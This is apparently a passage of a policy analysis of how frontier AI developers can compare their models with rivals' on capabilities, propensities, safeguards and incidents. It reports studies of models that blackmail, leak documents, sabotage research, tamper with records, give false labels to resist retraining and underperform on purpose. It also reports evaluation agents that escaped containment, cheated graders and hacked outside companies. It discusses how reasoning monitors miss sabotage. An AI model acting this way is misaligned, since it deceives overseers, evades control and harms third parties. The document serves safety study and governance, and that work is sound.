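| 50% | Results not matched by question | About 180 |

Few benchmarks for dangerous capabilities have thousands of questions. CAISI's hacking set has 285. That is far too few to show that two equally strong models differ by less than 3 points, but it is enough when one model is truly 10 points weaker. The test therefore suits a small model that is much weaker than its reference. A company that wants to release a model as strong as the reference will usually lack the evidence, unless it accepts a wider margin.

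The calculation covers only the luck of which questions are in the test and how the models answer them, not differences in test conditions. If the rival's published 60% came from a scaffold that added 10 points, a company with a weaker scaffold could ask 3,300 questions and get a precise estimate that still mixed the effect of the scaffolds with the difference between the models. Repeating each of the 200 questions ten times doesn't help much. It gives a steadier score on those questions, but the models might compare differently on others.

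### Several benchmarks at once

The Code's condition applies to every relevant benchmark, which makes it harder for an equally capable model to pass. If a company runs five independent benchmarks, each with 80% power, the model passes all five 33% of the time (0.8⁵). For an 80% chance of passing all five, each benchmark would need about 96% power, which would take about 6,000 questions per model instead of 3,300. Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so the chance of passing all five would probably be somewhat higher than 33%.

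Because the model must pass every benchmark, adding more doesn't raise the risk of a false pass above 5%, as long as the company keeps the ones its model fails. But a company that expects its model to fail one of five benchmarks two times out of three has a strong incentive to find a reason to drop that benchmark. The company should therefore commit to the list in advance, as CAISI did.

### Why averages aren't enough

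The company can halve the number of questions it needs by giving both models the same questions and comparing the results question by question. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, and that difficulty cancels out in the comparison. If two models each score 60% on 200 questions, a correlation of 0.5 between their results lowers the upper bound on the difference between them from 8.1 points to 5.7.

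Readers can't do this calculation from a system card that gives only an average, even if both companies used the same questions, because the average doesn't show which questions the model solved. Each model solved 120 of the 200. If they solved the same 120, they differed on no questions, and the usual formula gives a bound of zero. If they had only 40 in common, the fewest possible, they differed on 160 questions, and the bound is 10.4 points.

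The company therefore needs the rival's result for each question, or it has to run the reference model itself. Running it is straightforward if the reference is an open-weight model or one of the company's own earlier models, and it also lets the company match the scaffold, the time limit and the grading. If the company has only a published average, it has to use the unmatched calculation and test on more questions.

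### Choosing the margin

The Code's phrase "negligible margin of error" could refer to two quantities that a company should keep separate. One is the uncertainty of the measurement, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. The other is the largest real increase in capability that the company is willing to ignore, which depends on what the increase would let an attacker do. If the company used its error bars as the margin, a less precise test would give it a larger margin.

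Results on realistic tasks can help with the second quantity. GPT-6 Astra scored 23 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's hacking challenges, and only Astra could take over AISI's hardened network. A 3-point margin would allow a rise about an eighth as large. It is doubtful whether this is negligible, because the ability to take over the network might appear suddenly somewhere between the two scores.

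The same difference in percentage points also means different things at different score levels. A rise from 60% to 63% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.14, while a rise from 95% to 98% multiplies them by about 2.6. Expressing the margin in odds, as on CAISI's scale, avoids this problem.

A margin does not help when a test is too easy for both models, because no model can beat a reference score of 98% by 3 points. In CAISI's results, Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly lower than GLM-5.2 on two sets of competition maths (97.1% against 98.6%, and 95.7% against 97.8%) and on the graduate-level science questions (90.9% against 91.4%). A company that used only these three benchmarks and took GLM-5.2 as the reference could have presented Opus 4.8 as the less capable model, even though Opus 4.8 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

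## What carries over from one model to another

A company that has compared its model with a rival's under matched conditions still has to decide what the result implies about everything the tests didn't cover. Suppose the rival's model turns out to be able to plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself. The company might reason as follows:

1. Its own model shares the features that produce this ability.
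2. Those features produced the ability in the rival's model.
3. They will therefore produce it in the company's model too.

Every inference from one model to another takes roughly this form, but usually nobody can identify the features. Developers can't point to the part of a model's training that made it good at finding software flaws, so a company has to rely on what it can observe, such as the models' general benchmark scores, who built them and how. The conclusion also holds only if nothing else in the new model prevents the effect.

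Even if the company ignores that complication, the uncertainties compound. If it is 80% sure that the models share the relevant features, and 70% sure that those features were the cause, there is only about a 56% chance that the argument holds. That is enough to justify a warning but not a reassurance. How confident the company can be depends largely on whether it is asking about a capability, a propensity or a safeguard.

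### Predicting capabilities from other models' scores

Capabilities carry over best, because a model that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) showed in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* that this pattern is consistent enough across companies to allow predictions. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families (sets of related models of different sizes, such as Meta's Llama 2) on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.

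They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in a large table of numbers. One quantity, which they interpreted as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores. Adding a second for reasoning and a third for programming raised this to about 97%. To predict how a model will do on some new test, the researchers put its three values, S₁ to S₃, into an S-shaped curve:

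predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃))

The numbers a and b₁ to b₃ describe the new test, and the researchers estimated them from models that had already taken it. A company could do the same with a set of hacking exercises by running them on a dozen released models, fitting the curve, and then predicting its own model's score from cheap, ordinary benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same results as their full set of 47.

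They checked the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. On two sets of tasks for AI agents, they predicted GPT-4's score from models that had scored more than 10% lower. They also published predictions in May 2024 and compared them four months later with the results of 20 newly released models, including one much larger than any used for fitting. The predictions held up well, even for some abilities that other researchers had thought would appear suddenly and unpredictably.

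Training computation was a much worse predictor, because companies differ in how efficiently they turn it into capability. Within a model family, computation and capability were closely related, but the relationship differed between families. This is another weakness of the AI Act's computing threshold, which treats 10^25 operations as the same evidence of capability no matter which company trained the model.

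The percentages make the predictions sound more precise than they are. Suppose models' scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points. A quantity that explains 80% of the variation leaves a typical error of about 7 points, and three quantities that together explain 97% leave about 3. These errors are for models already in the data, and predictions for a new model will usually be worse. A company can therefore use such a prediction to decide which tests it needs, but not to show that its model is within 3 points of a reference.

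Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies a similar idea to current models. It combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one scale, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. For each benchmark, Epoch AI also fits a curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the research behind the index, calls the work an early attempt and lists making the underlying scores more comparable as one of the remaining tasks.

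Epoch AI has also measured how similarly benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that when one model beats another on one benchmark, it also does so on a second benchmark about 77% of the time. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as between those from the same field (0.79).

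Benchmarks probably agree less when a company is comparing two models released in the same month. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks in its data have results from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common.

### When a model departs from its general level

The index predicts some benchmarks much better than others. Its rank correlation with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. On the same bell-curve assumption, the model with the higher index value also scores higher on the benchmark about 91% of the time at the top of this range, but only 66% at the bottom. This comparison favors the index, because Epoch AI calculated it from these same benchmarks.

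Unusual training data can make a model's abilities differ greatly from what its index value suggests. Moonshot removed hacking material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company could also do the opposite and train a model of modest general ability on a large collection of working attacks, and the index value would then understate the model's risk. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that each benchmark is sensitive to a different mix of abilities, so a programming test responds less to progress in mathematics. An index built mostly from programming and mathematics tests may barely change when a model gains a new skill in virology.

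Small differences in general capability can also matter a lot on a hard test. In data published by Epoch AI, GPT-5 nano had an index value of 138.8 and solved 8% of the FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini, only 3.2 points higher, solved 19%. Epoch AI gives o3 a value of 147.1, with a 90% confidence interval that is also 3.2 points wide. So the uncertainty in one model's index value can be as large as the gap between two models when one solves more than twice as many problems as the other.

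Changes in how companies build models can make old trends useless for forecasting. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, came out in September 2024. Since then, the best index value has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among models without this kind of reasoning. A company that had extrapolated from the older type would have badly underestimated what its rivals could release a year later.

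A company can check its own testing by comparing a new model's scores with those of other models at the same general level. Suppose those models solve about half of a set of hacking exercises and the new model solves a fifth. The new model may really be weak at hacking, but the company should first suspect that its tests failed to elicit the model's full ability. The model might also have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI (2025) describes a test in which its researchers led o3 to believe that a high score would cause it to lose abilities. In its written reasoning, o3 planned to get some answers wrong.

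### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

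The random baseline makes the agreement look somewhat more remarkable than it is. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so two people who had never met would often choose the same one. An error in the answer key would also inflate agreement, since two models that both gave the right answer would count as making the same mistake. But these explanations don't easily account for the differences Kim and colleagues found between pairs of models. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 7 points higher when the models came from the same company and 8 points higher when they had the same basic architecture.

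More accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, the researchers' estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to 74% of the questions they both got wrong. If the models came from the same company, that figure would be only 2 percentage points higher. This may be because frontier companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods, though the study can't establish this.

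Correlated errors between models give a company reason to take a rival's failures seriously when it gathers evidence about its own model. They also make three rivals' system cards weaker evidence than three independent sources would be. Suppose three models each overlook 20% of the dangerous requests in a test. All three would overlook less than 1% of the requests if their errors were independent, but 20% if their errors were identical.

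Shared mistakes also affect tests in which one AI model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers as the answer key and found that it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong where it had erred. A company that used an older model's answers to grade a stronger new one, for example on virology questions, would underestimate what the new model knows.

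### The same situations, different behaviour

Two models can have nearly the same abilities and still behave very differently. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models had to answer factual questions without looking anything up. OpenAI's o3 nearly always answered, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often declined. Yet the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was roughly the same for all three.

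Other studies also find that models with similar capabilities can behave differently. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested how well 14 models work out what a user actually wants. On a shopping task that all of them could do almost equally well, their results on this measure varied nearly threefold. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found models with near-identical reasoning scores that reacted in opposite ways to a user's false claim. The paper concludes that such traits come directly from deliberate training choices. That is plausible, but the researchers compared finished models and couldn't vary the training to check.

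The clearest evidence comes from testing many companies' models in the same scenario. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, from June 2025, studied 16 models and included the experiment in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive. In some versions of that experiment, the model learned that another model would replace it, and in some it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. A separate scenario had no threat of replacement, only a conflicting goal and a chance to leak confidential documents to a competitor. The table shows how often eight of the models misbehaved in 100 runs of each.

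| Model | Blackmail: replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking documents: conflicting goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

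Anthropic developed the scenarios by adjusting them until two Claude models misbehaved, so it is striking that most of the other companies' models misbehaved too. The finding carried over well as a warning, but the rates did not. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta have the same blackmail rate in the first column, but without the conflicting goal, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing while Grok 3 Beta still did so half the time. A company that had seen only the first column might have concluded that the two models were equally prone to blackmail, and for the same reason.

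Across all 16 models, the rank correlation is 0.82 between the two blackmail scenarios, but only 0.57 between blackmail with both motives and leaking. Knowing which models blackmail most therefore helps somewhat to predict which will leak documents, though less than one ordinary benchmark typically helps to predict another. Models from the same developer did not always behave similarly either. In the scenario with only the threat of replacement, rates for Anthropic's own seven models ranged from 1% to 86%.

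Newer models show an even more uneven pattern. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from six companies in several simulated jobs. In one, the model worked on an AI research project that included an experiment it had objected to, and the researchers looked for secret sabotage. In another, a company founder asked the model to help hide a suspicious payment to himself, and the researchers counted how often it tampered with the records.

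In a third experiment, the model acted as a grader. It read a transcript in which another model refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, then had to label whether that model had followed them. According to the prompt, a truthful label would be used to train away such refusals.

| Model | Secret sabotage | Tampering with records | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
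| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |

No model in the table is the safest in all three experiments. Opus 4.8 almost never helped to hide the payment but gave false labels 74% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on sabotage but well on labels. The labelling result seems to depend on the consequences of the labels. When the researchers reversed the warning, so that false labels rather than accurate ones would train refusals away, Opus 4.8's rate of false labels fell to 3%.

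Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these rates. They adjusted the sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and every refusal in the labelling experiment came from a Claude model defending values that other Claude models are likely to share. A different search might have found scenarios in which GPT-5.5 behaves worst. The number of runs is also small. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, at a 95% confidence level.

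Differences between versions are a problem for companies that rely on their own earlier models as evidence about newer ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash never did, a gap too large to be chance. A company that had tested only one of them would have been badly wrong about the other. The newer model did better here, but that isn't guaranteed.

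### Whether models have a general character

Single scenarios may exaggerate how unpredictable models are, as single exam questions would with students. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) averaged results over 904 scenarios that tested whether models stayed honest, resisted manipulation, accepted correction and so on. They tested 24 models from nine companies, and an AI grader scored each response from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each company's models scored at least 4, for the six companies with three or more models in the study.

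| Company | Models tested | Lowest to highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 80–90% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 64–87% |
| Google | 4 | 61–71% |
| Alibaba | 4 | 53–66% |
| Meta | 3 | 51–57% |
| Mistral | 3 | 43–49% |

A model's developer predicts its average score fairly well. For every company except OpenAI, the models scored within 13 points of each other, while the range across all models was 47 points. OpenAI's wider range included GPT-4o, which was much older than its best model, GPT-5.2. A company therefore has more reason to expect its next model's average score to resemble its last model's than a rival's.

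Petrova and Burden also found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others, much as benchmark scores correlate. The main exception was self-preservation, on which models that did well elsewhere tended to do worse. The grader, Claude Opus 4.5, often agreed with people about a model's score (the correlation was 0.84) but rarely about which faults the model had shown. The correlation between behaviours could therefore partly reflect the grader's overall impression of a response.

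Part of such a pattern could also come from ability, since a more capable model may better understand what its developers want. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) removed the part of the scores that capability could explain. In what remained, the strongest common factor accounted for 28.8% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. The analysis covered only a few OpenAI models. The figure is far below the nearly 80% that one factor explains in ordinary benchmarks, and this comparison is still informative even though the benchmark figure comes from a study that used different models and tests.

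Models with similar averages can also fail in different ways. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), AI auditors ran models from several companies through 181 simulated situations. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed about equally well overall. But GPT models were the least likely to take drastic steps nobody had asked for, while Grok 4 often took them and then misled the user about it. A company whose model resembled Grok 4 would learn little about this risk from a rival's good overall score.

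In its cross-test, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios that tempted models to deceive or break rules, repeating each one 100 times. Here too, the two companies' models had almost the same average rates of such behavior, although OpenAI had developed most of the scenarios against its own smaller models. But each model did especially well or badly in particular scenarios.

All these rates may be too low if models detect that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of detecting a test. Two models with the same published rate could behave differently in real use if one detects tests more readily than the other.

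### Safeguards

Each developer decides separately how to safeguard its models, so there is little reason to expect safeguards to match across developers. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed that safeguards can differ greatly even between variants of a single model, and models from two companies are unlikely to be more alike by default.

In the cross-test between OpenAI and Anthropic, the differences between models depended on the type of protection. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were slightly better than OpenAI's o3 at following the developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores in a test of keeping a password secret. By choosing among these results, a company could have argued that one model's safeguards were better than, worse than or equal to another's.

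Models from the same company differed at least as much as models from different companies. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic judged o3 better aligned (behaving more as its developers intended) than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both companies found that reasoning models resisted jailbreaks better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. A model's type may therefore be a better guide to its risks than its developer's name, though not a conclusive one.

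These results mainly cover the protections trained into the models, because both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the exercise. A customer would also have faced filters and account monitoring, which a company can change without changing the model. It is impossible to tell from a model's architecture or scores how many suspicious requests its developer allows before banning an account.

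Different models share some weaknesses. In one of OpenAI's tests, the hardest prompt got past six of seven models. Petrova and Burden likewise found that resistance to adversarial inputs was weak across model families. But an attack that fails on a rival's model may still work on the company's own. Even the two best models in OpenAI's test tended to fail on different kinds of prompt.

Safeguards that use an AI model as a monitor also take on that model's propensities. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a company that switched its grader from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 without changing anything else would have seen false labels rise from 11% to 74%. With a stricter definition of what counts as following instructions, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92% of the time. The company would have to test the monitor again after every such change, even if the new model were more capable.

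### Different architectures and unreadable reasoning

For capabilities, a company should give more weight to a rival model's measured performance than to how that model is built. The models in the observational scaling study differed in design and training data, yet their scores fitted a common pattern. Kim and colleagues found that a shared architecture made models' errors more alike, but also that accurate models with different architectures made many of the same errors.

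The effect of architecture on behaviour is harder to predict. In OpenAI's scenarios about deception and rule-breaking, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of such behaviour at each company. Claude Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off. A company can't assume that adding reasoning to a well-behaved model will preserve or improve its behaviour.

Architecture can most directly change how easily people notice misbehaviour. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as text, which a developer can monitor for signs of deception. OpenAI found that o3 was typically explicit when it planned to lie. Opus 4 often avoided words connected with lying even as it deceived someone, so its reasoning was harder to interpret. A monitor that works well on o3 might therefore miss the same behaviour in Opus 4.

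A model that did most of its reasoning internally, without writing it out, would be a more extreme case. Suppose two models each attempt sabotage in 1,000 out of 100,000 tasks. A monitor that reads the first model's reasoning catches 90% of the attempts, and 100 succeed unnoticed. The second model's reasoning is unreadable, so the monitor can check only its actions. It catches 40% of the attempts, and 600 succeed unnoticed. The models have equal capabilities and propensities, but the second causes six times as much undetected sabotage.

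Readable reasoning isn't fully reliable, because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A company that moves to a less readable design should at least find out how many problems it caught only by reading the reasoning, since it will need another way to catch them.

### How well each property carries over

| Kind of property | How well it carries over | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
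| General capability | Well, even between companies | Ruan and colleagues predicted stronger models' scores from weaker ones' |
| A specific dangerous capability | Unevenly, especially if the training data was unusual | In data from Epoch AI, general level correlates between 0.46 and 0.96 with single benchmarks |
| Mistakes on factual questions | Fairly well, most of all between accurate models | Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on shared errors, against 33% by chance |
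| Average behaviour over many situations | Fairly well within a company, poorly between companies | Petrova and Burden found pass rates from 43% to 90% |
| Behaviour in one situation | Poorly, even between versions from one company | Lynch and colleagues saw 13 of 20 runs go wrong with one Gemini Flash model and none with another |
| Strength of safeguards | Poorly | OpenAI found that the order of the models changed with the type of protection |
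| Weaknesses in safeguards | Often enough to justify a test | The hardest prompt in one test by OpenAI got past six of seven models |
| Readability of reasoning | Poorly | OpenAI found deception easier to spot in o3's reasoning than in Opus 4's |

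## Incidents at one company as warnings for others

When another company's model causes harm, a provider has to work out whether its own model could do the same. Most incidents depend on a chain of five links, and the provider can check each one separately. The model had the capability to do the damage and a propensity to do it. Its setting gave it the access it needed. A safeguard failed, and somebody suffered harm as a result. (If a criminal used the model on purpose, the propensity that matters is the model's willingness to go along with the request.)

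If one of the conditions that led to an incident is missing at another company, the same incident can't happen there, but a different one could. For example, one company's agent might delete a customer's database while tidying up files. Another company's agent may be just as careless but have no permission to delete anything. It could still email the wrong file to a stranger.

### What the Code requires after a rival's incident

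Under Measure 1.3 of the Code (in the Future of Life Institute's copy), a Signatory must assess its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the Signatory's adherence to it. One example is a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, if it probably means that one of the Signatory's own models poses an unacceptable risk. The Signatory must then check whether its procedures suit its models now and over the next 12 months, and whether it has been following them.

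Under Measure 7.6, the company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. A serious incident or near miss with a similar model is again an example of such grounds. The same grounds also require a new full risk assessment.

If the incident happened during a rival's internal testing, Measure 1.3 probably fits better. A Model Report concerns a model on the market, whereas the Framework also takes into account models that the company is still developing or uses only internally.

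The definition of a similar model includes affordances, which leaves a possible loophole. If a rival's agent had an accidental route to the internet, a company could argue that its own agent isn't similar because it has no such route. This argument would excuse the company from checking for one, even though it may not know about such a route until it checks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The system accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face logged more than 17,000 events over five days but couldn't tell which model was responsible, according to Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

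OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking a difficult hacking test that required them to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal research model, though agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another, but they found previously unknown flaws in a shared software service, used it to reach the internet and exchange messages, and searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

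The full scale emerged gradually. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into four accounts on four outside services. A month later, METR's investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

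### What a rival could infer

A rival with a comparable agent should assume that it shares the first link, and can check with its own hacking tests. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

The propensity is harder to judge because it depended partly on the task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents had already cheated their way to the right answer, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. A rival that rewards its agents for results and gives them tasks that may be impossible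 has reason to look for the same habit. It should run many copies, because some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and refused to join in.

Access and safeguards depend more on the company than on the model. Another company can look for services that connect its test environment to the internet and list its unmonitored test runs. OpenAI had software that scanned its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on the tests in which agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people handling a related outage in July didn't realise how significant the agents' communication was.

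The last link, harm, depends little on how similar the models are, because any capable agent that gets onto the internet can reach the same outside companies.

The rival should be careful about extending the warning to products that customers already use. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during these exercises, and found that the instructions and supporting software used in ChatGPT can reduce the rate more than a hundredfold, which would bring a rate of 10% of runs below 0.1%.

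### What a rival couldn't know

In July, outsiders knew much less than this. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, first published by the legal journal Lawfare, listed questions that OpenAI's first announcement left open: how secure the test environment had been, what prompts and incentives the agents had, how the models' safeguards differed from those of public models, and whether there had been earlier signs. The first two matter a great deal to a rival, because the escape is mostly a lesson about test environments unless the agents got out of a well-built one without pressure from the prompt, in which case it is a lesson about models.

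OpenAI answered many of these questions five weeks later. But a rival still can't run the research model or examine its training, so it can't measure how closely its own model resembles OpenAI's. OpenAI also asked two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the early signs in May and the events of 19 July, when the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

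### What other companies found when they looked

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, without waiting for the details, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet. Within another day it had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed anything.

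| Link | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Combined previously unknown software flaws | Used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords |
| Propensity | Some recognised that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued | Mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise |
| Access | Broke out of a closed environment | Had an internet connection by mistake |
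| Failed safeguard | Public safeguards off, reasoning not monitored | Public safeguards off, logs not monitored in real time |
| Harm | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other services | Break-ins at three organisations |

The first three links differ, but the harm was of the same kind. Anthropic searched for the result, a model on the internet that should have been offline. If it had looked only for agents that used unknown flaws to escape, it might have found nothing. A company that reads about a rival's incident should also search for the result, because it can't list in advance all the ways its own model might produce it.

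Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) takes the same view of the laboratories' recent testing failures in general, and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If so, other companies should mainly check their test environments.

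That is good advice, but it leaves out that the damage from the same mistaken connection depended partly on the model. In four of Anthropic's six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but didn't stop. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it wasn't. Only a newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

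Other companies had similar cases. Meta confirmed one involving its Muse Spark model and attributed it to a misconfiguration by its evaluator, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026). In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports Google's September statement that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, partly by guessing credentials. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped a test or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

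A fault at an outside evaluator could affect several companies at once, even if their models have little in common. Anthropic's incidents happened in or around test environments run by Irregular, which also tests OpenAI's models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic has called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments.

### Whether anyone had to report it

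Other companies could act on this incident because OpenAI and Hugging Face published it. Arnold and Llerena argue that US state law may not have required OpenAI to report it at all. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm of a kind that didn't occur here, such as bodily injury. The fourth has three conditions:

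1. The model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.
3. It demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

They thought the first two were arguable and the third was the hardest to meet, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries. California officials later said the incident hadn't reached the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

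Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the fourth category is circular. Nobody can establish whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about future risk, without the details a report is supposed to provide. They would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks. That rule is also better for warning other companies, though it is vaguer. They accept that a regulator would have to refine it over time.

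OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably fell outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement weakens the argument for an exemption because Sol, unlike the research model, wasn't purely internal.

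Near misses are even less likely to reach other companies. The Code gives Signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach but sets no deadline for a near miss. OpenAI filed a separate EU report after its agents took over a German wiki. Nobody had demonstrated measurable harm, so it was unclear which deadline applied, if any, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

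In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and officials began designing a disclosure process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

### From no incidents to safety

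In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) called the July attack the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. A company that checked the public record in June would have found no such incidents, although Claude had been involved in one as early as April.

Even a perfect record proves less than it seems to. Say a rival's model has handled one million sessions without an incident. If the true rate is p per session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no incidents is

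(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000p)

If a rival's model has run a million sessions without an incident, that record is still compatible with a rate of about three incidents per million sessions. At that rate, the chance of seeing no incidents in a million sessions is e^(−3), or about 5%. In general, after n sessions without an incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A company whose own model handles ten million sessions could therefore see thirty incidents. The rival would need 30 million sessions without an incident to lower that number to one.

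The calculation assumes that both models have the same users and safeguards, and that the rival detects every incident. It also assumes that the models behave alike, but models often differ in their propensities.

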